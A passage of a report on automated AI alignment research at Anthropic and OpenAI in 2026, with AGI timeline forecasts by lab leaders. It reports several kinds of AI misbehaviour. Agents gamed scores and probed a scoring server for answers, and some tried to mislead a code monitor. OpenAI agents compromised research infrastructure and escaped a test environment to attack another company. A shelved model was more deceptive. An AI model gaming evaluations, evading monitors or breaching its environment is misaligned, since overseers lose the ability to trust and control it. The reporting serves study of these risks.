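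The method failed in roughly this way when the team tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and performance rose by half a point, within the range of random variation. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in too simple a way, and they tested only one idea. Still, the trial gives no evidence that the agents' work improved a production model.

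The results on new tasks were mixed too. With some settings adjusted, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. The agents were good at finding tricks that suited particular models and data, but some of those tricks didn't work elsewhere.

They also tried to game the score. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others trained many versions with different random settings and kept whichever scored best by luck.

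In a cleverer trick, an agent used the scoring server to find correct answers. It changed its prediction on one example, left the others alone and checked whether the score went up. It did this for the five examples it was least sure about. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

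Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, so the score of 0.97 is a real result on the test. But because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the test data also guided their search, and the score probably overstates how well the method would do on fresh data. The tests in mathematics and coding are better evidence, though their results are less impressive.

Wen and colleagues conclude that automating research of this kind is "already practical" when a problem has a clear score. They hope to extend this to problems without one. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked generally, researchers could use it to train later agents to judge less clear-cut questions, such as whether a research project is well designed. As with other bootstrapping proposals, somebody still has to establish that the method works on judgements that nobody can score.

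The report gives no date for any of this. Leike had once hoped to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. By then, his new team could automate work on one well-defined problem, which the researchers had chosen partly because it suited automation.

### August 2026: ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied a task closer to ordinary alignment training. Agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), privacy violations and reward hacking.

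Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the published research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

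For each benchmark, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

fraction closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. In a separate test, working on only one benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalised.

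The agents closed part of the gap on all ten problems, from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For every problem, the best method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The models usually also behaved better in Petri's simulated conversations. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the April experiment offered, although researchers already knew how to test for these behaviours.

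For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents averaged 85% across several runs. But Anthropic reports that the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human idea on that problem.

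The contest was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best attempt favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones.

The agents' low cost is part of their appeal. On the four problems where a person had a usable idea that scored above zero, the team of five agents beat that score after an average of 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues paid $4 per agent-hour for model use, so those 43 agent-hours cost about $170, not counting the training chips. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

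Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve the results, and Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That conclusion applies to choosing a training method. People had already chosen the ten problems and approved the benchmarks, which takes much of the judgement that alignment research requires. All the agents had also read the same literature, and they often settled on its most popular technique. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one published method.

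The test on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to the situation developers expect to face, because the researcher, Claude Sonnet 5, was the weaker model. The difference was small, with Sonnet scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index of general ability and the unfinished Opus scoring 158. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

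The winning set had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls the method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the two had different jobs. Sonnet was trying to improve its score on an audit that covered only the ten chosen failures. The unfinished Opus had also received some alignment-related training. The team did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, as they would have to in a production model.

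Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This was the only kind of cheating that ever worked. In ten runs, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating.

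The low rate is encouraging, but the model that reviewed the suspicious runs was also Opus 4.8, and copies of one model may miss the same things. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Anthropic says automated alignment training "could become practical in the near term", and Chen and colleagues limit the same claim to "well-characterized failures". Neither gives a year, so nobody will be able to prove the forecast wrong.

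Chen and colleagues also explain why such work might not keep pace with capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train and test. A more dangerous failure might appear only after a model has worked on its own for several days, and might be rare even then, so testing a single fix could require many long runs. Some failures will have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. If AI research speeds up in early 2027, the failures today's agents are good at fixing may not be the ones that matter most.

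### Interpretability work with an 18-month horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team has also shortened its planning horizon. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components that people can interpret. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it is also pursuing new ways of studying how models think.

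One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Chen and colleagues' monitoring relied partly on agents writing down their plans to cheat, so automated alignment research will need other safeguards if this trend continues. The team is working on tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. It also spends more time investigating incidents in which Claude has misbehaved, which often involves working out what the model was "thinking".

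Six to 18 months from the announcement is June 2027 to June 2028. If Anthropic's systems could automate top research teams in early 2027, much of this work would arrive after they had started doing so. However, Lindsey uses the period to explain which projects the team favours, and doesn't promise that any particular tool will be ready by the end of it.

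## September 2026: OpenAI reports that it has met the research intern target

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated research intern. It had set September 2026 as the target eleven months earlier. The post also gave figures on how OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. It defined an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

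Pachocki had made most of this definition public in the spring, but OpenAI published the full version only when it declared the target met, so outsiders could not agree beforehand on what would count as meeting it. The definition covers only what the system can do and omits the original aim that the intern would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers.

Without a success rate, the definition fits a system that finishes one three-day task in ten as well as one that finishes nine.

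### What OpenAI measured

The most widely quoted figure is the 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the staff's. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI adds up how long its agents run and converts the total into eight-hour days. An agent that runs around the clock therefore counts as three workdays, even if it spends the whole night on an idea that fails, and about one such agent per researcher would be enough to produce the figure. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day people work, but it measures only running time.

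"Researcher" is a broad term here too. OpenAI uses it for everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The spending figures have similar limits. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and it doesn't disclose its own costs. According to Long Yue, in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the charts, the median researcher's agents were producing 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as in December 2025. That is a huge change in working habits, but people who don't pay for the tokens have little reason to economise. The software developer Simon Willison (2026)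 also thought OpenAI's experience resembled that of "pretty much everyone else", since 2026 was the year coding agents took off. However, OpenAI says that use grew faster among its researchers than in its other teams.

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This measure is closer to research progress, but OpenAI warns that its computing power also grew significantly over the period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Experiments that take little effort may also be less informative on average, because a researcher who can run one with a single request will try ideas that previously weren't promising enough to be worth the trouble.

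Evidence from OpenAI's internal help services is less dramatic, but harder to dismiss. Researchers used to take technical problems to office hours or post them in a channel that other teams answered. Attendance at several teams' office hours fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in the channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Agents seem to be solving problems that researchers used to bring to colleagues.

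OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August. According to Long, code for research and infrastructure grew most, by 198,200 tokens per researcher per day, followed by technical help and review (158,800) and by launching, monitoring and debugging runs (133,100). High-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output.

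This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But token counts are a poor measure of influence. An agent may need thousands of tokens to write a program and only a dozen to recommend dropping a project, so agents could affect research plans a good deal while using few tokens on planning.

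The original goal was to accelerate researchers. OpenAI says its findings fit the impression, common among its staff, that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It also expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the work that agents can't do will become the bottleneck. The following month, Google found no significant overall speed-up in its own research. The impression of OpenAI's staff is reasonable evidence because they do the work every day, but it isn't a measurement, and METR's earlier findings give some reason to distrust people's judgements of how much AI speeds them up.

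### Can the intern do tasks of a few days?

The agents' success rate is the measure most directly relevant to the definition. OpenAI had an AI classifier examine researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 were unclear. The reported rate would be 40/60, or 67%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Leaving out the unclear sessions also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and the results of much alignment research are not easy to check.

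People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI does not say how much help they gave, which could range from correcting a file name to replacing a bad experimental design.

These are also the longest tasks OpenAI discusses in the body of the post. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, these tasks are at most a third as long as they need to be. OpenAI gives no success rate or example there for tasks of two or three days.

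Figures from other sources help a little. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra, METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test, if it counted cheating as success. The lower figure is the relevant one for an intern, because a supervisor can reassign a task that has openly failed but may build on a faked result for weeks.

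On September 29, Tejal Patwardhan, who leads OpenAI's research on post-training (the later stages of training a model), said the company's models completed, with no human help, more than a third of tasks that take a day, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. In November, OpenAI reported that its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

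| Source | Length of task for a person | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.3 hours | 50% success, with cheating counted as failure | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 4 to 8 hours | More than half of the successes involved an intervention | Allowed |
| Patwardhan, September 2026 | One day | More than a third completed | None |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 2 to 4 hours | 46% completed | None |

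METR's figure is the most favourable, probably because METR sets its tasks in advance and has a clear way to score them. A real request from a researcher may depend on unfinished code and on decisions that nobody wrote down.

OpenAI's own figures allow a very rough estimate for three-day tasks. Suppose that each doubling in length reduces the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. If agents complete 46% of three-hour tasks and 34% of eight-hour tasks, that factor is about 0.70. Going from 8 hours to 24 is about 1.58 doublings, so

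odds at 24 hours ≈ 0.515 × 0.70^1.58 ≈ 0.29,

which is a success rate of about 23%. The two figures date from different months and may describe different kinds of task, so the estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

However, the definition allows human direction, and agents would do better than this with someone correcting them. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible if it means that its system can do some three-day tasks with supervision. The September figures don't show that it can, and they wouldn't support a claim that it does such tasks reliably.

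Another test would be whether researchers prefer the system to a human intern. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. That is only one employee's opinion, but it compares the system with a human intern, which none of the September measures do.

### Alignment's share of the evidence

OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because the research could help solve alignment. But none of its usage figures separate alignment research from other work, so they don't show how much of it the agents did. Epoch AI's categories describe the stage of research rather than its purpose, so code for detecting deception and code for raising a mathematics score would both count as building.

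Anthropic's two experiments in 2026 reveal less about how a whole company works, but in them Anthropic at least gave agents alignment problems and scored the results. OpenAI could publish something comparable by sorting the same sessions by purpose as well as by stage. That would also show whether agents succeed less often at alignment tasks, as we would expect if Bowkis and colleagues are right.

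The post gives only one figure specifically about safety, and it is for computing power. Because of an emergency, most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning runs between July 20 and August 6, weighted by the chips they used, were meant to test safety and security improvements.

### The training pause in July and August

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the container service that gives agents closed-off computing environments during training, then restored it with significant extra restrictions. After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, had people attack them to find weaknesses, and extended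 its monitoring.

Some other research resumed under stronger controls, and some remained on hold. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply as teams adapted to the new environment.

On August 7, OpenAI added the restrictions on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities, and the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the decline.

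These percentages also show how large the other models' share was. If *A* is the computing power going to Astra-class models before August 7 and *O* is the amount going to all the others, then

0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. The total fell by only 0.15 × 0.592 × *A*, or about 2%.

OpenAI put safety work ahead of its schedule when it stopped training models that it planned to sell, though it did so in response to damage that had already happened. This seems to have delayed its timetable only slightly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only days before the September 6 post, and it announced the intern on time.

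OpenAI concludes from the shift between models that computing power is valuable and flexible, so researchers will find another use for whatever a restriction frees up. It suggests that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how best to use the freed computing power. That power could have gone to alignment research, for instance, but OpenAI reports only that the pattern is consistent with some training and experiments moving to other models. Restricting one model can therefore make that model safer to work on without giving alignment researchers any more time overall.

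OpenAI says it has since raised its standards and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### The conditions for going on to March 2028

OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it gives no measure of that progress. In the same post, it admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to "aligned, full RSI".

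Both statements can be true, because an AI researcher that works under human supervision would fall short of full recursive self-improvement. But only the first has a date. By March 2028, OpenAI could have a system that can drive much of its own development and still not know how to let it do so safely.

OpenAI says that if it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, it will respond appropriately, including by slowing or stopping the development or release of systems that it can't sufficiently protect. It adds that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make rapid RSI a good idea, and that whether to proceed should depend on people's ability to stay in control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI doesn't define an unacceptable risk or explain how the public would make such a choice. It wants the law to require AI companies to track their progress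 towards RSI in public, and promises to keep reporting its own progress in the meantime.

The condition also depends on OpenAI noticing the risk, which may become harder for three reasons that Pachocki gives in an essay published the same day. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself untouched. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitoring its internal activity, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If so, the March 2028 date depends partly on monitoring research that has no target date.

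### Reactions to the announcement

The technology site Gear Live objected in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". It thought the figures were probably accurate but noted that nobody outside OpenAI could check them. It also thought the need for human help limited what the milestone proved, although human interns need managing too.

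To its credit, OpenAI published several figures that weaken its case, including how often people had to intervene, though no law required it to. But publishing the figures doesn't settle who should decide whether they are good enough. An outside evaluator could take a random sample of tasks lasting several days, including the unclear cases, and record how much help the agents needed.

Gear Live proposed the simpler test of whether OpenAI releases better models faster than it used to. The public cares more about that than about how long agents run. But the test wouldn't isolate the intern's contribution, because OpenAI has also been adding computing power, and stricter safety requirements could delay releases even if research were speeding up.

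Kahn focused on the contrast between the two documents OpenAI published that day. One reported faster research, while in the other Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

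Pachocki's reasons for continuing are that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI systems, and that working towards RSI is the only way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier. The second reason is difficult to reconcile with a slowdown unless other companies slow down too. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for RSI at OpenAI, made much the same point, welcoming voluntary slowdowns but saying it was hard to rely on every company to carry them out when necessary.

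That comment appears in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considered Pachocki's essay probably the best account of the situation from inside a major laboratory. He agreed that companies should speed up alignment and slow down capabilities, because the first would not be enough on its own. But he thought OpenAI's default plan was still to move quickly towards RSI, and wanted it to back its words with commitments. He also disliked the choice to put RSI ahead of mathematics research, and would rather have AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself.

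Others whom Mowshowitz quotes were more pessimistic. Michael L. Chen wrote that "all three pillars of a safety case" seemed about to fall. The pillars are the arguments that a model is too weak to do serious harm, that people can monitor it well enough to stop it, and that it is aligned. Chen expected highly capable agents that were neither aligned nor monitored well enough to be stopped. Nikola Jurkovic saw no good reason to expect that people could align or control the first superintelligences. Neither objection depends on whether the intern meets OpenAI's definition. If the pessimists are right, a better intern could make matters worse by helping such systems arrive sooner.

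### Developments since September

Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference on September 29. "We now have an AI research intern," he said, adding that OpenAI had reached the goal a few weeks earlier. According to Constantin, Altman said the company had predicted it would reach the goal within twelve months. In October 2025 he had presented it as a target that OpenAI might miss.

That same week, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model that had been planned for October. Altman said the model had done a little worse on a few evaluations and that OpenAI had made the decision out of an "abundance of caution". Other accounts suggest a more serious problem. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment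 tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

This decision is stronger evidence that OpenAI will give up a date for safety reasons than the summer pause was, because OpenAI acted on test results before releasing the model. But the date was for a product, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company has not yet had to choose between its safety standards and the March 2028 target.

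On November 18, OpenAI followed up the September post with one subtitled *The jagged frontier*, about how uneven its agents' abilities are. Its new material included researchers' own views of AI and a capability index. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). By then, the heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI still described people as "central to AI development".

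A system with abilities this uneven can be very useful, as long as people know which tasks to give it. The unevenness would be a bigger obstacle for an automated AI researcher, because a project lasting several weeks includes many kinds of task, and one the system can't do may delay all the others.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed the March 2028 date since September. How ambitious the date looks depends on the measure. Suppose an automated AI researcher has to succeed half the time at a month-long project, about 160 hours of work, without help. Starting from METR's figure of 11.3 hours in June 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would have to double about 3.8 times in 21 months, or once every five and a half months. That is slower than the pace implied by OpenAI's intern target. Starting from the roughly three-hour tasks that agents were completing almost half the time in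 November, it would have to double 5.7 times in 16 months, or about once every 2.8 months.

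## When Altman, Amodei and Hassabis say AGI will arrive

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all publicly forecast human-level AI since 2023. In their most recent dated forecasts, Hassabis expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, and Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive in 2027. Altman now calls AGI a poorly defined term and seldom names a year for it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI is already here.

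These dates are forecasts, not targets. The last column of the table gives phrases like "two to three years" as calendar years, counted from the day of the statement.

| Who and when | Term | Definition behind it | Hedge | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | AI above expert level | Beats experts in most fields | Conceivable within ten years | By 2033 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | None given | Possible in "a few thousand days", or longer | About 2030 to 2035 |
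| Altman, December 2024 | AGI | None given | "My guess" | No year, but sooner than most people think |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | "Confident" about how to build it | No year |
| Altman, September 2025 | "Extraordinarily capable models" | Can do things people can't | Would be "very surprised" otherwise | By 2030 |
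| Altman, early 2026 | AGI | None given | "Basically" built, later "spiritual" | Already here, then withdrawn |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early superintelligence | None given | May be a couple of years away | About 2028 |
| Altman, August 2026 | AGI inside OpenAI | None given | An estimate, reported second-hand | By December 2026 |
| Amodei, August 2023 | No special term | Seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Could happen | 2025 to 2026 |
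| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Could take much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei, January 2025 | No special term | "Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | Two to three years | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI | Much as in October 2024 | Expected | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | As in October 2024 | Could be considerably further off | 2027 to early 2028 at the earliest |
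| Hassabis, May 2023 | AGI | Human-level cognition | A few years, maybe a decade | By about 2033 |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI | All the cognitive abilities people have | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| Hassabis, April 2026 | AGI | The same | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | AGI | The same | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | The same | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

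### Altman: bolder words and fewer dates

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote on OpenAI's website that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, he meant between March 2030 and September 2035. Fortune (2025) places the phrase in a later essay.

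That December, Altman began to describe AGI as a less important event. Alex Heath of The Verge quotes him as guessing that AGI would come sooner than most people think "and it will matter much less". Altman expected life to go on mostly as before, with a long stretch of progress between AGI and superintelligence, and thought that many of the dangers OpenAI had warned about would come after AGI.

Altman's best-known statement came in a January 2025 essay, *Reflections*, in which he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The statement gives no date, though many people read it as a forecast. The essay's one dated forecast was that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. A month later, in *Three Observations*, he described AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, which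 is an easier standard to meet than outperforming people at most work.

Altman gave a firmer date in September 2025, when he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable" models by 2030 that could do things people can't, as Fortune (2025) reported. Calculators and chess programs already do things people can't, so how much this predicts depends largely on what he meant by "extraordinarily capable". The next month he made a more concrete prediction that an outsider could, at least in principle, check. Asked when AI would do 85% of the work of running a significant division of OpenAI, he answered, "Some small single-digit number of years," according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

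In 2026 Altman told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. At a summit in India in February, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, at least two years sooner than he had forecast in 2024.

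By July Altman considered AGI very close and thought GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to Long Yue's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese summary of a podcast interview. On another podcast that month he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The term usually means a point at which machine intelligence overtakes people and technological progress becomes impossible to predict. But Altman means a gradual change that begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

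Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, he said, were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman's gradual version of the singularity is also hard to disprove, because almost any new ability could count as a sign that it has begun.

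### What OpenAI said about AGI when it released Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and several headlines that day announced the arrival of AGI, based on Brockman's remarks at a briefing for reporters. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said of the moment when AGI arrives, "I think it might be about this model," and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, he also said he would leave readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there."

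When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He had earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Brockman was therefore giving his own opinion. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, goes a little further and reports that the company considers Astra the likely start of AGI. But Brockman wasn't sure which model would count as AGI. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI总裁*, a Chinese report on an interview recorded before the release, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

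Altman was much less enthusiastic about the term. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that days before the release, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" on a podcast and said he was inclined to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that on September 15, an interviewer asked him whether AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically viable work. He agreed, but said that people define it very differently and that arguing about whether "we are there" can distract from how much is changing. He didn't say in that answer whether Astra qualified.

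In August, Altman told *TIME* that he expected OpenAI to declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). If Brockman's remarks count as a declaration, the forecast came true three months early. If only a formal announcement counts, OpenAI has until the end of the month to make one. Brockman's answer about contracts suggests that it now has little reason to do so.

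### Amodei: much the same window since January 2025

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thought that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. He avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. The system he described is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and it can work by itself for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and Amodei called the result "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

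Anthropic made the forecast firmer in March 2025. In a submission to the US government, which was preparing a national plan for AI, the company said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It cited Amodei's essay, though the essay had given only an earliest date.

Others made a similar change. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a January 2025 article said Amodei predicted that AI could surpass human intelligence "by 2026". Unlike "by 2026", "as early as 2026" is compatible with AI reaching that level in 2040.

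Amodei's forecasts have been fairly steady since then. At Davos in January 2025, he forecast that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's report *'It's Soon'* in India's *Free Press Journal*. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of AI, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. Both ranges run from January 2027 to January 2028.

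He gave two main reasons in the 2026 essay. AI had been improving at a steady exponential rate for about a decade, and it was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He thought AI might be able to build its own successors without human help within one to two years. His date for powerful AI therefore depends partly on AI research becoming automated. If people still limit the pace of that research, as OpenAI and Google both reported in autumn 2026, powerful AI should arrive later than he predicted.

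On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei said he was about 90% confident that powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses", would arrive within ten years. He also had a hunch, at around 50/50, that it would take only one to three years. That leaves a roughly even chance that it won't have arrived by early 2029.

Anthropic updated its roadmap in October 2026 and still gives "as soon as early 2027" for systems that could automate top research teams. Only the early end of the March 2025 forecast has passed, and Anthropic still describes the technology as something to prepare for.

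### Hassabis: the latest dates and the biggest revisions

In May 2023 Hassabis said that AGI could be a few years away, or maybe a decade. In March 2025 he said five to ten years. The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026) recounts how he revised his forecast several times in 2026. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. In June, at Stanford's business school, he narrowed the forecast to three to five years, give or take a year at most. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that it would take two to three years and that he was "updating nearer and nearer."

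Between March 2025 and October 2026, a span of 19 months, the midpoint of his range moved about 41 months earlier, from September 2032 to April 2029. He has mostly ruled out the slow scenarios he used to take seriously. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 to 2029, while the earliest moved only from 2030 to 2028.

The exact sequence of Hassabis's forecasts is disputed, and they may have changed less steadily than this. Kanchwala points out that other outlets reported longer forecasts from him at Davos and at the Indian summit in February 2026.

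It is also unclear what changed Hassabis's mind. The Paper points to progress at Isomorphic Labs, which had reported much more accurate predictions of how proteins bind to other molecules and hoped to begin its first human trial soon. That would be a good reason to expect faster drug discovery, but it is weak evidence that one system will soon have every cognitive ability that people have. Hassabis is more confident than Google DeepMind's safety researchers were in 2025, when they called powerful AI by 2030 plausible.

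His early date is more striking because he requires AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just high scores on narrow tests. In what he calls the Einstein test, researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein had worked out by 1915. The system couldn't simply repeat the theory, because it would be missing from the training data.

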